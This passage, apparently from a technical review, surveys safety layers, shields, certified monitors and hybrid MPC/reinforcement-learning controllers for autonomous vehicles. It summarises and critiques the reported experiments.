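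They tested this in simulations of a roundabout and a junction, with 12 to 16 vehicles and ten policies deliberately left unsafe. Each layer was used in 60 one-minute runs. Without a layer, there were 1.39 collisions per kilometre. Five layers that looked only one step ahead reduced this to between 0.25 and 1.22, and every remaining collision followed a step in which the optimisation had no solution. With the layer that looked ahead to a standstill, there were no collisions, and more vehicles reached their destinations than without a layer. This layer took 12.6 milliseconds per step.

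The researchers also tested a replacement layer that used the same predictions but switched to full braking whenever the policy's action failed the check. It also had no collisions, but it switched to full braking 65.7 times per 1,000 vehicle steps, compared with 3.3 for their own layer, which first tried to find a nearby safe action. Projection therefore avoided many of the abrupt stops that replacement caused in traffic, although it had done worse in the drone task.

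This guarantee requires every vehicle to be automated, run the same kind of layer and share its position and route without delay. The simulated cars moved exactly according to the model in the proof, and the simulation had no pedestrians or cyclists. Xu and colleagues leave traffic with human drivers to future work.

In a comparison with recorded human driving on the same roundabout, the simulated cars had no collisions and took a median of 10.3 seconds, compared with 12.0 for the human drivers. They gained most of that time by entering when a circulating car was as little as about 1.4 seconds away, whereas people typically waited for a gap of about 3.9 seconds. The layer had no rule about right of way, so it allowed a car to pull out and make another one brake.

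Once a collision is unavoidable, looking further ahead cannot help. For that case, *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the action with the least predicted harm. One network is trained to estimate the worst violation that will follow each action. A second learns to choose actions close to the policy's choice while avoiding those with a predicted violation. If every action has one, the penalty for harm outweighs the incentive to stay close to the policy's choice, so the same network moves towards the least harmful action without switching to a separate emergency mode.

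In simulation, a humanoid robot that was pushed hard learned to give up its balance and fall away from a person nearby. A car could use the same idea to slow down before an unavoidable crash, though Zhang and colleagues have not tested their method on a car. The harm estimate is learned, and they say that it is not a formal certificate, but the method can respond sensibly in situations that a proof cannot cover.

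### Making the controller show its evidence

All the layers above rely on perception to locate obstacles. If perception reports a leader's speed as 25 m/s when it is 23, the layer enforces a gap of 51 metres instead of the required 57. If perception misses the leader, the layer permits full acceleration. Krasowski and colleagues accept that a provably safe vehicle also needs perception verified to keep its errors within known bounds.

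Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that giving the layer its own perception does not solve the problem. They want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, avoids needless braking and catches real dangers. A simple monitor brakes when the number of nearby laser reflections passes a threshold. In snow, a threshold high enough to prevent braking for snowflakes is also high enough to miss a motorcycle. Telling the two apart requires complicated software, which is again hard to verify.

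Jackson and colleagues require the main controller to submit a certificate with each action. The certificate contains the action and a selection of sensor readings meant to show that the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings digitally, so the controller can leave some out but cannot invent or alter any. A small monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient. Checking the evidence is easy, even though finding it may take complicated software.

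In their main example, the car wants to continue straight ahead. Each laser reflection shows that nothing blocked the line between the scanner and the point it hit. The monitor checks three conditions:

- Every point in the certificate is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
- The spaces between neighbouring points are smaller than a set limit.

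If all three hold, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than those spaces can be within the stopping distance. The controller may leave out reflections from snowflakes because enough other points remain. If it leaves out a real obstacle, the missing points create a hole and the monitor rejects the certificate.

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when there was only confetti ahead. When they altered the controller to ignore the cables, the monitor blocked the car. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its software libraries. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code met its specification.

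The monitor still relies on the sensor being accurate. If the scanner left out the rays affected by the laser faults in the hallway experiments, a certificate would expose the faults because the missing rays would create a hole. But if a ray bounced off a shiny surface, hit a distant wall and returned, the scanner would sign an authentic reading with the wrong distance, and the monitor would accept it.

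The laser certificate also contains no information about what an object is or how it moves. A paper bag blocks the car as a rock does, and a thin pole can fit between the laser points. In the car-following example, the car's stopping distance is 90 metres, so the monitor would reject any certificate while the leader was 51 metres ahead. For ordinary motorway traffic, the certificate would also need evidence of the leader's speed. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding conditions from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for keeping safe distances, but they did not build such a certificate.

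The approach also limits which controllers a manufacturer can use. A modular system already identifies the reflections that belong to obstacles, so it can send the rest to the monitor. A network that turns camera images directly into a trajectory does not sort reflections this way. A written reason such as "the road ahead is clear" would not help, because the monitor has no simple way to check it.

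## A shield for highway driving that explains what it forbids

While the car is driving, a constraint layer based on reachable sets works out which actions are safe. If a model divides traffic into a finite number of situations, software can instead work out the safe actions for every situation in advance and store them in a table. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built such a shield in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* and added decision trees that show why it blocks an action. A neural network still drives the car, whereas in the earlier experiments a tree replaced the network.

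### From a traffic model to a table of permitted actions

The model is a Markov decision process with a finite list of states and actions and a probability for each possible next state. A state might combine the car's lane, its speed and the distance to the car ahead in whole metres. Engineers keep the list short by leaving out whatever does not affect safety. They must also write a function that matches the car's observations to a state in the model. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) warn in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that building such a model can take considerable effort and expertise.

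Software then calculates the risk of each action by adding up, over all possible next states:

probability of the next state × risk of the next state

The risk of a state is the risk of its safest action, or 100% if the car has already broken the safety rule. If an action leads to a state with a 50% risk in 10% of cases and to a state with no risk otherwise, the action's risk is 5%. The calculation assumes that the car takes the safest action at every later step, so an action counts as too risky only if its risk is too high even when the car drives as safely as possible afterwards.

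In Rieder and colleagues' introductory example, the car is at position 3 and an object is at position 7. If the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after the next step. To complete the example, suppose a braking car moves one position in each of the next two steps and then stops. If the car brakes now, it stops at position 5. If it keeps its speed for one step and then brakes, it reaches position 7 and hits the object. Keeping the speed therefore has a risk of 1, even though the collision is three steps away.

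The designer sets the highest tolerable risk, and the software sorts all states into four classes:

- Safe: every action is within the limit.
- Critical: some actions are within the limit and others exceed it.
- Dangerous: every action exceeds the limit, but the car has not broken the safety rule yet.
- Unsafe: the car has broken the safety rule.

At position 3 the car is in a critical state. At position 5, at the same speed, it would be in a dangerous one. In critical states the shield removes risky actions from the policy's options, which is a form of masking. In dangerous states it permits only the lowest-risk action, though a designer could specify a fixed response instead, such as braking.

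Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that when the tolerable risk is zero, such a shield ensures that a car starting in a safe enough state never breaks the rule, and it never interferes with a policy that was already safe. Both guarantees hold only within the model.

The shield checks each decision separately, so with a limit above zero the risks accumulate. A car that takes a 5% risk in each of 20 decisions has a 64% chance of an accident. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can have both properties when the limit is above zero. Suppose each trip leads to one of two junctions with equal probability, and the limit is a 50% chance of a crash. A policy that always crashes at the first junction and never at the second is just within the limit, but one that crashes at both is not. When the car reaches the first junction, the shield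 cannot distinguish the two policies, because it has no information about what the car would have done at the second.

Even a correct table explains very little, because it lists permitted actions without reasons. Rieder and colleagues' largest highway shield has 232,216 such entries. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, describes a shield from the user's perspective as "a sort of black box". Turning the whole table into one decision tree helps, but the tree can still be large because the shield often permits several actions at once. With five possible actions, a leaf might have to list any of 31 combinations.

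### Three levels of explanation

Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into three trees, which answer different questions about the same situation.

The Level 1 tree shows why the current state is risky. The software builds this tree before the car drives, and the tree sorts states into the four classes. In the example, the tree classifies the state as critical because the object is 4 metres away, within the critical range of 3 to 10 metres.

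The Level 2 tree shows which actions the shield permits. The software builds it on request, using only the states that reach the same leaf of the Level 1 tree. Here the shield permits only braking, because the distance is under 5 metres. At more than 5 metres, the car could also keep its speed.

The Level 3 tree shows what would follow a forbidden action. If the car kept its speed, it would move to position 5 while the object stayed at position 7. From there, the distance between them would fall to zero within two steps even if the car braked.

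When outcomes depend on chance, the Level 3 tree collects the most probable paths to an accident until their combined probability exceeds the limit. Rieder and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated figure crossing slippery ice with holes in it, where the limit was 7.5%. For one forbidden move, the tree showed paths with a combined probability of 8%, which is enough to justify blocking the move without listing every other way to fall in.

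The Level 1 tree classifies every state in the model exactly as the shield does, whereas the trees copied from networks only approximate them. Engineers can keep the trees small by adding calculated inputs, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated, because one test on such an input can replace many tests on the original inputs.

### The highway experiment

Rieder and colleagues tested the method in a highway simulator with two or three lanes. The car could change lanes or do nothing, and in half the versions it could also accelerate and brake between 20 and 29 m/s. The shield had to keep the car at least 20 metres from other vehicles, with a tolerable risk of zero and no time limit.

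The table compares the number of entries in the shield with the number of nodes in the trees. The Level 2 figures are averages.

| Version | Shield | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

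Most of the reduction comes from using a tree rather than from splitting it. At fixed speed, the single tree is already so small that splitting it saves nothing. But with variable speed on three lanes, explaining one situation takes two trees with about 102 nodes in total instead of one with 555. Some trees are much larger than average. In the two-lane version with variable speed, one Level 2 tree has 81 nodes and the others are small.

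The three-lane Level 1 tree is large because it has to cover special cases, such as moving to the right-hand lane and braking before reaching the car ahead in that lane. Rieder and colleagues found that adding another calculated input would shrink the tree drastically, but identifying that input requires knowledge of driving.

Computing the shields took between 0.1 and 50 seconds on a laptop. Computing a Level 2 tree took 1.3 seconds on average in the two-lane version with variable speed and up to 3.6 seconds in the largest version. That is fast enough for an investigator but too slow to warn a driver before the car acts.

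The traffic in these models is very simple, as the two-lane versions track one other vehicle and the three-lane versions track two. The two-lane model with variable speed is also deterministic, so the car ahead cannot brake unexpectedly. With the braking values used earlier for the safe following distance, the car behind needs a gap of 25.5 metres when both cars travel at 25 m/s, so 20 metres would not be enough on a real road. Pranger and Könighofer describe a stricter model in which other road users always make the worst possible choice. It would give a stronger guarantee, but the shield would permit fewer actions.

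Rieder and colleagues did not test whether people understand the explanations. They measured only the number of nodes and left a user study to future work. Tree size is a poor substitute for such a study, because people's understanding and their preferences can differ. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's decisions more accurately from a tree than from a written description, yet they rated one version of the text more useful than the tree. Researchers could test the shield's explanations by asking people to predict which actions it would block in new situations.

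### Why the policy chose what it did

The trees explain what the shield forbids, but not why the policy chooses one permitted action over another. At position 3, braking is the only permitted action, so the trees fully explain why the car brakes. But if the road is clear and the policy moves to the left lane, the Level 1 tree shows only that the state is safe and every action is allowed, and the reason for the lane change remains in the network's weights.

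This matters for an approval decision because a car can obey the shield and still drive badly. It might change lanes every few seconds or brake hard for no reason, and the trees would not show or explain this behavior.

*D'BEAST* (2026) addresses part of this question by linking a driving agent's decision to its logged bad experiences. To test an explanation, the researchers remove the experiences said to have deterred the agent from an alternative action and check whether it now chooses that action. They also remove the same number of unrelated bad experiences, which should leave the decision unchanged. Like the experiments that edited a driving model's written reasons, both removals test whether the stated cause affects the action.

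### Checking whether reality still fits the model

The shield and its explanations depend on an accurate traffic model. In the three-lane version with variable speed, the car crashed a few times during training despite the shield, and Rieder and colleagues attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in their model. They had already added the car's previous action to each state, because the car's speed in the simulator depended on it. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the trees will still show braking as safe, with a clear reason.

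A car can at least check whether the model is still accurate. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), propose a method called Justified Speculative Control. It starts from equations of motion and a proof like the one for the stop-sign rule, and uses a theorem prover to derive two checks:

- The controller monitor checks whether the proof permits an action.
- The model monitor checks whether the car's last movement fits the equations.

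Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. According to the equations, it should move 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s. If the sensors report a different result, the model monitor fails.

As long as the last movement fits the model, the policy can choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. Otherwise, it can choose any action, including full acceleration towards the car ahead. Fulton and Platzer argue that a false model no longer justifies the restrictions. On ice, for example, the proof might permit only braking when steering around the obstacle would be better. But there is no particular reason to expect a policy that was never trained on ice to find the better action, and the safety guarantee no longer applies. The monitor also detects a deviation only after it has happened.

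Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple simulated cruise control that could accelerate, brake or keep its speed relative to the car ahead. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states. It never crashed when the model was accurate, while a policy trained without the monitors crashed from 10,492 of those states. However, most of the monitored policy's runs were safe because the car braked too much. It fell behind the car ahead in 12,375 runs and followed it steadily in only 473 (3.7%). Fulton and Platzer write that their method fell behind less often than ordinary learning, but their table shows the opposite, with 2,284 such runs for the ordinary policy.

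The researchers then made the model wrong by shifting the distance between the cars by two units, with a probability of 5%. The monitored policy crashed from 5 starting states and the ordinary one from 10,561. The shifts were brief, so the restrictions probably returned at the next step. Raising the perturbation setting to 50% led to 41 crashes, which fell to 34 when the policy was also rewarded for returning to situations that the model described correctly.

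A persistent error is more serious, because the monitor may fail at every step and leave the policy unrestricted for the whole trip. In a later experiment, described in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) multiplied the acceleration by an unknown factor that stayed constant throughout each episode. Justified Speculative Control crashed 204 times in 1,000 training episodes.

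Their new method had no crashes. It starts with several candidate models and permits an action only if it is safe under every one of them. It discards any model that the observations contradict. With candidate braking values of 4, 6 and 8 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s must at first allow 50 metres to stop. Once it has measured its braking at 6 m/s², 33 metres are enough. The proof requires one of the candidates to be accurate. If the observations rule out all of them, the published algorithm again permits any action, because there is no model left to check it against.

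*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) proposes a more cautious response. When an observation violates an assumption, the software pauses normal operation, rewrites the assumption and computes a new shield. If no shield can satisfy the original safety rules under the new assumption, it weakens the rules as well. An engineer can read the changes and see what was given up. The researchers tested this on a mine pump and a video game. A car on a motorway cannot simply pause, so it would need a safe way to slow down or stop while the software computes the new shield.

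When the probabilities are the only uncertain part of the model, the car can estimate them from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that recomputes the shield as observations accumulate. If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it. The cautious shield is safer, but it can prevent the car from collecting the data that would narrow the range.

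In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) tested shields on games and a media-streaming task. When data were limited, shields based on single estimates often missed the required safety level, while those based on ranges met it. They also point out that never observing an event does not prove it impossible. The engineer must either list all possible transitions in advance or assume a minimum probability for each. If the list omits pedestrians on the motorway, the shield will not account for them, however much data is collected on the listed transitions.

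## Sharing control between a learned policy and a conventional controller

A shield or other constraint layer intervenes only when the policy picks an action that violates the layer's constraints. In a hybrid design, a conventional controller also helps control the car during normal driving. It can blend its commands with the policy's, alternate with the policy, or do all the driving with settings that the policy chooses.

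The conventional controller is usually model predictive control (MPC). *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the strengths of MPC and reinforcement learning as nearly complementary. MPC can guarantee that a vehicle respects given limits, to the extent that its model is accurate, and it suits tasks with little data. Reinforcement learning has difficulty with safety but does well when training data is plentiful. The cruise-control comparison by Lin and colleagues fits this description, since MPC handled unfamiliar gaps better and the learned policy was better at handling delays that MPC's model left out.

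### How model predictive control works

Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, uses MPC to steer a simulated car back to the middle of a path at a constant 15 m/s. Every 0.05 seconds, the controller goes through four steps:

1. It reads the car's distance from the path, heading error, sideways speed and rate of turning.
2. It uses equations of motion to predict how a sequence of 15 steering angles would change these values over the next 0.75 seconds, or about 11 metres.
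3. It finds the sequence with the lowest cost that respects the steering limits.
4. It applies the first angle and discards the other 14.

The cost of each planned step is:

14y² + 5h² + s² + 2r² + 0.06δ² + 1.5(change in δ)²

Here y is the distance from the path, h the heading error, s the sideways speed, r the rate of turning and δ the steering angle. The steering angle may not exceed 0.4 radians (23 degrees) or change by more than 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) per step. Because the equations of motion are linear and the cost contains only squares, the search is a quadratic program, as it was for control barrier functions.

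An engineer can inspect all of this. If the steering is too jerky, raising the 1.5 weight makes it smoother, and the engineer can view the controller's whole plan at any moment. Finding good weights still takes work, and Tatari tried 243 combinations. MPC is also harder to read than the two-line car-following formula, because finding the steering angle for a given state requires solving the optimisation.

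MPC, like a constraint layer that looks only a short way ahead, can steer the car into a state from which no plan respects the limits. Engineers usually prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, a group of states where a simple known controller can keep the car within its limits forever. The rest of the old plan, followed by that controller, is then always a valid new plan. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

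Tatari's MPC has no terminal set, and it limits the steering but not the distance from the path. There is therefore no proof that the car will stay in its lane, even without a learned policy.

### Blending two steering commands

Tatari also trained a steering policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that encourages varied actions during training. The policy receives the same four values as the MPC. The hybrid controller then mixes the two steering angles:

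command = (1 − α) × MPC's angle + α × policy's angle

The steering angle is a weighted average of the MPC's output and the learned policy's output, where the policy's share α lies between 0 and 1. If the MPC outputs 2 degrees, the policy outputs 5 and α is 0.3, the car steers at 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 degrees. The software clips the result to 23 degrees in either direction. Tatari sets α through a number λ, with α = λ / (1 + λ), so a λ of 0 gives pure MPC and a λ of 1 gives equal shares. The tests used a λ of 12, which gave the policy a share of about 92%.

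In the basic test, the car started 20 centimetres from the path, pointing 2.9 degrees away from it, and drove for 20 seconds. The other tests doubled one of these starting errors, added random disturbances or made the tyres 20% less stiff than the controllers assumed. Tatari compared the blend with its two components and with a PID controller, a simple conventional method based on the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The table shows the typical (root mean square) distance from the path in centimetres. Results for controllers that use a learned policy are averages over five separately trained policies.

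| Test | PID | MPC | Policy | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.19 | 2.83 | 1.67 | 1.71 |
| Larger distance at the start | 5.22 | 5.02 | 3.40 | 3.47 |
| Larger heading error at the start | 4.46 | 4.02 | 2.27 | 2.34 |
| Random disturbances | 3.18 | 2.82 | 1.67 | 1.71 |
| Less stiff tyres | 3.63 | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.83 |

The policy followed the path more closely than the MPC in every test, and the blend did almost as well as the policy. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two controllers weight distance from the path relative to steering changes. Distance gets 20 times the weight of steering changes in the policy's reward, but only about 9 times in the MPC's objective. On average, the MPC steered about half as much as the policy. All the tests ran in a simulator with linear equations and a fixed speed, and the policy had trained on the same equations that the MPC uses for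 its predictions.

The more important test used 25 starting positions with each of the five policies, or 125 runs per controller. A run failed if the car strayed more than 1 metre from the path. The MPC and the PID controller never failed. The policy failed in three runs, and the blend failed in the same three.

All three failures began 40 centimetres from the path with the car pointing 5.7 degrees away from it, at the limit of the training conditions. The policy steered fully in the wrong direction. With a share of 8%, the MPC can contribute at most 1.8 degrees, so even if it steers fully left while the policy steers fully right, the car still steers about 19 degrees to the right. With equal shares, the two commands would cancel out and the wheels would point straight ahead, so the MPC can outweigh a policy at full lock only if the learned share is below one half.

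Tatari chose the 92% share using the basic test, in which none of the policies failed, so the choice did not account for these failures. A smaller share would have made the steering only slightly less accurate in that test. With equal shares, the typical distance from the path was 2.02 centimetres, still 29% less than with the MPC alone.

Tatari proposes lowering the learned policy's share of control whenever the car meets unfamiliar conditions. These could be detected from the car's own position and heading, from other vehicles' messages about the road, or from a mismatch between predicted and measured movement. In the three failed runs, the car would have left the range of distances covered in training within one step, so a check on its position could have caught the problem. Messages about slippery roads would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with the simulated road. Tatari has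 not yet tested any of these ways of adjusting the share.

If the policy is arbitrarily bad, the blend guarantees only that the steering angle stays within 23 degrees, which clipping the policy's output would guarantee without any MPC. That limit offers little protection, because holding a 23-degree steering angle at 15 m/s would take a sideways acceleration of about 34 m/s², more than three times what ordinary tyres can provide. The blend also does not preserve the MPC's limit on sudden steering changes, because the policy's part of the command can jump by more than 40 degrees in one step. An engineer can still record both angles and calculate how much each contributed, but the MPC, which is the interpretable part, has only 8% of the weight.

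### When two safe commands make an unsafe one

Blending can fail even if each controller would succeed alone. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road, and the car has to move 2 metres sideways to get past. The MPC plans to pass on the left and the policy on the right. With equal shares, the steering commands cancel out and the car drives straight into the obstacle. With a learned share of 0.3, a car with linear equations of motion moves 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 metres to the left, which is not far enough.

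The same can happen with speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s is 20 metres from a point that another car will occupy from 2.2 to 3 seconds from now. If the first car accelerates at 2 m/s², its rear end, 5 metres behind its front, clears the point after 2.1 seconds. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 12.5 metres. Averaging the two commands makes it brake at 1 m/s², so it reaches the point after 2.25 seconds, when the other car is there.

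In both examples, the average falls into a gap between two separate groups of safe commands. If the safe commands form one unbroken range, any average of two safe commands is also safe. For example, when a car has to brake at 2 m/s² or more behind another car, mixing a command of 3 m/s² with one of 5 m/s² always gives enough braking. Blending is therefore better suited to staying in a lane or keeping a following distance than to choosing a way around an obstacle. A filter that corrects the policy's action avoids the problem if it checks the command the car will carry out.

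Tatari describes a version closer to such a filter, in which the MPC treats the policy's angle as a preference while searching for a plan. This version would also apply the limit on steering changes to the final command. The published formula still does not limit the distance from the path, and Tatari plans to add a terminal set in later work.

### Switching when the evidence favours the policy

Switching between controllers avoids averaging their outputs, because only one drives at a time. *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a rule-based program drives by default. The learned policy takes over only when the program seems to be in difficulty and confidence in the policy is high. In a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination did better than either one alone.

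*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea to a car that keeps collecting data as it drives. The learned policy acts only if a cautious estimate of its expected return from that point on is higher than the expected return of the existing driving policy.

Suppose the conventional controller has a value of 80 in some situation and the policy's estimated value is 90, plus or minus 15. The cautious estimate for the policy is 90 − 15 = 75, so the conventional controller stays in control, even though the policy's estimated value is higher. After more driving, the estimate is still 90 but the margin has shrunk to 6. The cautious estimate is now 84, so the policy takes over.

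The 2021 method calculates confidence with the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem, a version of the central limit theorem. For an average of n independent results, the theorem gives a 95% margin of about:

1.96 × standard deviation / √n

Cutting the margin from 15 to 6 takes 6.25 times as much data. If the return has a standard deviation of 50, that means about 267 trips instead of about 43.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues evaluated the 2023 method in simulation and on an experimental vehicle. They report that it matched or outperformed the default driver at every stage and improved in various cases. They also demonstrated it on a vehicle at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2023) quotes a team member saying that performance kept improving as the cars covered more distance. These trials show the method can run on a real car, but a demonstration at one event is far too short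 to measure how often rare crashes occur.

### How a switch handled left turns

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), from the same group at Tsinghua University, describe a related method for making such a switch in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on left turns across traffic at a junction without traffic lights.

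The existing driver is a conventional planner. It generates seven candidate trajectories, predicts the other cars' movements with a simple model, such as one that assumes they drive straight on at constant speed, and picks the best-scoring trajectory with no predicted collision. If there is none, it brakes. The learned policy chooses from the same seven trajectories and a braking option.

Ten neural networks estimate the value of each choice. They start from different random weights and train on different random selections of the data, so they should disagree where data is scarce. The policy may act only if three conditions hold:

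- The networks' average value for its action is at least as high as for the planner's.
- The share of networks that prefer its action is above a set threshold.
- Training has covered both actions in similar states at least a set number of times.

In one recorded turn, the vehicle reached a state that training had never covered, and the policy would have continued through the junction. The planner took over and braked almost to a standstill, avoiding a possible collision. The policy completed the turn a few tenths of a second later.

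In tests of 1,000 attempted turns at each stage of training, the hybrid's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8%, and it always did better than the planner. The policy alone needed about 120,000 training steps to overtake the planner, so the switch made a partly trained policy useful much earlier.

The count of earlier training examples appears to be an important part of the switch. The networks' disagreement was 0.005 in a state with 431 training examples, 0.013 in one with 38 and 0.017 in one with none. It was thus only slightly higher with no examples than with 38. Zhou and colleagues found that the hybrid performed worse without the count.

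Both thresholds were set by hand. A stricter threshold would be more cautious, but in this test success declined when the policy needed the support of more than about 40% of the networks, because it then acted less often.

### What guaranteed improvement assumes

Cao, Jiang and colleagues describe their method as providing "guaranteed continuous improvement", meaning that more training always improves or maintains performance. The reasoning behind such claims is sound if the estimated values are correct. If the car replaces one of the existing planner's decisions with a better one and then returns control, the expected value of the trip rises. Each further replacement of this kind raises it again, so a car that switches only when the learned action is at least as good can't do worse on average than the planner alone. Zhou and colleagues train their networks to estimate the value used in this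 argument, which is the value of taking an action once and then letting the planner drive.

Small errors in the estimated values add up. A ten-second turn contains 100 decisions. If a success is worth 1 and the switch accepts an action 0.002 worse than the planner's at every decision, the total loss can reach 0.2, or 20 percentage points in the success rate, ignoring the discount factor.

The margins in the Olympic method's forerunner also depend on the data containing the important events. Suppose the policy completes the 267 trips from the earlier example without a crash and averages 90. At 95% confidence, those trips would be consistent with a true crash rate of about 1.1%. If a crash counts as −1,000, this rate would lower the policy's true value to about 78, below the existing driver's 80. The formula would still give a margin of 6, because it measures only the variation in the recorded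 trips.

The switch makes more mistakes as it makes more comparisons. A 95% margin leaves a 2.5% chance that the true value is below the cautious estimate. If the policy is slightly worse than the existing driver in 10,000 situations, the switch could wrongly select it in up to about 250 of them. The existing driver's value is also an estimate, so it needs its own margin.

The data must also come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Zhou and colleagues count training examples by the positions, speeds and headings of the vehicles. An icy junction looks the same as a dry one by these measures, so the count may be high even though the car has never driven there on ice. All ten networks could agree and be wrong, since none was trained on data from ice.

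Evidence about the policy's actions also comes only from trying them. In the left-turn experiment, the car did this in about 30,000 simulated training episodes, where crashes were harmless. On the road, the existing driver may never take the action in question, so its data provides little evidence of what would follow. That leaves letting the policy experiment in traffic or relying on a simulator, which brings back the simulation-to-reality gap. Changing the policy's weights during operation adds further risks.

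Finally, an improvement in value is an improvement in safety only if the reward reflects safety. In the left-turn experiment, a completed turn earned 1, while a collision and getting stuck both earned 0. Suppose the planner gets stuck in 30 turns out of 100, and the policy would complete 20 of these but crash in the other 10. By the switch's criterion, this would be a clear improvement. The reported success rate doesn't separate the two kinds of failure either, so the remaining 5.2% could be harmless waiting, collisions or a mixture.

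Unlike a blend, a switch prevents a terrible policy from doing harm if the value estimates are reliable, because it never selects that policy. But in Zhou and colleagues' design, the ten networks that evaluate the policy also select its actions. If their estimates are badly wrong, the system can select a dangerous trajectory and accept it. The only protections left are that the count still gives the planner control in unfamiliar states, and that the car can follow only a prepared trajectory or brake. That trajectory may be one that the planner's collision check has rejected.

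People can inspect the planner's rules, the counts and a record of which controller was driving at each moment, but they can't see why the networks gave the policy's action a high value.

Newer work uses moments when the policy is in trouble to improve it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, let the learned policy drive by default and transfer control to a person, a rule-based controller or another policy when the predicted risk is too high. The risk combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with the uncertainty of the prediction:

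risk = β × predicted violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty

The threshold falls when recent predictions have been poor. For example, a predicted risk of 0.3 might be acceptable on a familiar road, where the threshold is 0.5, but not on an unfamiliar one, where it is 0.2. When the substitute takes over, the policy learns from the substitute's actions. The researchers report fewer safety violations in simulation and in tests with a mobile robot. However, their rule doesn't check whether the substitute would do any better. It also relies on a learned model to predict the risk, and if that model misses a danger, the policy stays in control however bad it is.

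*DTCCL* (2025), co-written by members of the Tsinghua group, applies a similar idea to autonomous buses. Each time the automated system has to give up control, cloud computers generate additional training data from the event and use it to improve the planner.

### Letting the policy adjust the MPC

In a third kind of hybrid, the model predictive controller (MPC) always controls the car, and the learned policy only adjusts the MPC's settings. The protection this gives depends on which settings the policy can change and which limits the MPC still enforces.

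*Learning the References of Online Model Predictive Control for Urban Self-Driving* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the policy a lot of freedom. The policy uses laser distances to choose a target position, heading and speed, and four weights that determine how strongly the MPC tracks them. The paper removes the MPC's constraints on collisions and road edges, so the policy must choose targets that keep the car safe. The table shows the results of 100 simulated trials per method on a three-lane road with six other cars.

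| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Timed out | Average speed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with learned targets | 90% | 10% | 0% | 8.36 m/s | 38 ms |
| Policy alone | 74% | 26% | 0% | 8.25 m/s | – |
| MPC with strict collision constraints | 64% | 24% | 12% | 5.32 m/s | 132 ms |
| MPC with collision penalties | 75% | 25% | 0% | 5.97 m/s | 76 ms |

The MPC with strict constraints collided in almost a quarter of its trials, even though it received the exact positions of the other cars. It assumed they would continue straight at constant speed, and its calculations took longer than the 100 milliseconds between planned steps.

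The hybrid did better than the other methods, but it still collided in one trial out of ten, which is far too often. The MPC limits speed, acceleration and steering angle however bad the learned policy is, but it will still drive into another car if the policy places the target on the far side of that car. Engineers can easily inspect the target, which Wang and colleagues display as a point on the road. It shows where the policy is directing the car but doesn't explain why the policy chose that point.

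In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024) restrict the policy much more. Their MPC steers a full-size car along a racing line, and the policy periodically selects one of 26 sets of weights for it. Some sets suit straights, some suit bends and a few are compromises. An optimisation program found them before the policy was trained, rejecting any that broke the MPC's limits or let the car stray too far from the line.

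The researchers conclude that even an untrained policy is safe, and in their experiments one drove well. An engineer can inspect every set and test it separately. But the program tested each set as a fixed setting for a whole drive, which does not prove that every sequence of switches between sets is safe. Rapid switching between two controllers can make a car swing from side to side even if each controller is stable on its own. An untrained policy is also not the worst case, since a worse policy might switch at exactly the wrong moments. The MPC can exceed some of its limits for a penalty, and the selected set determines how large that penalty is.

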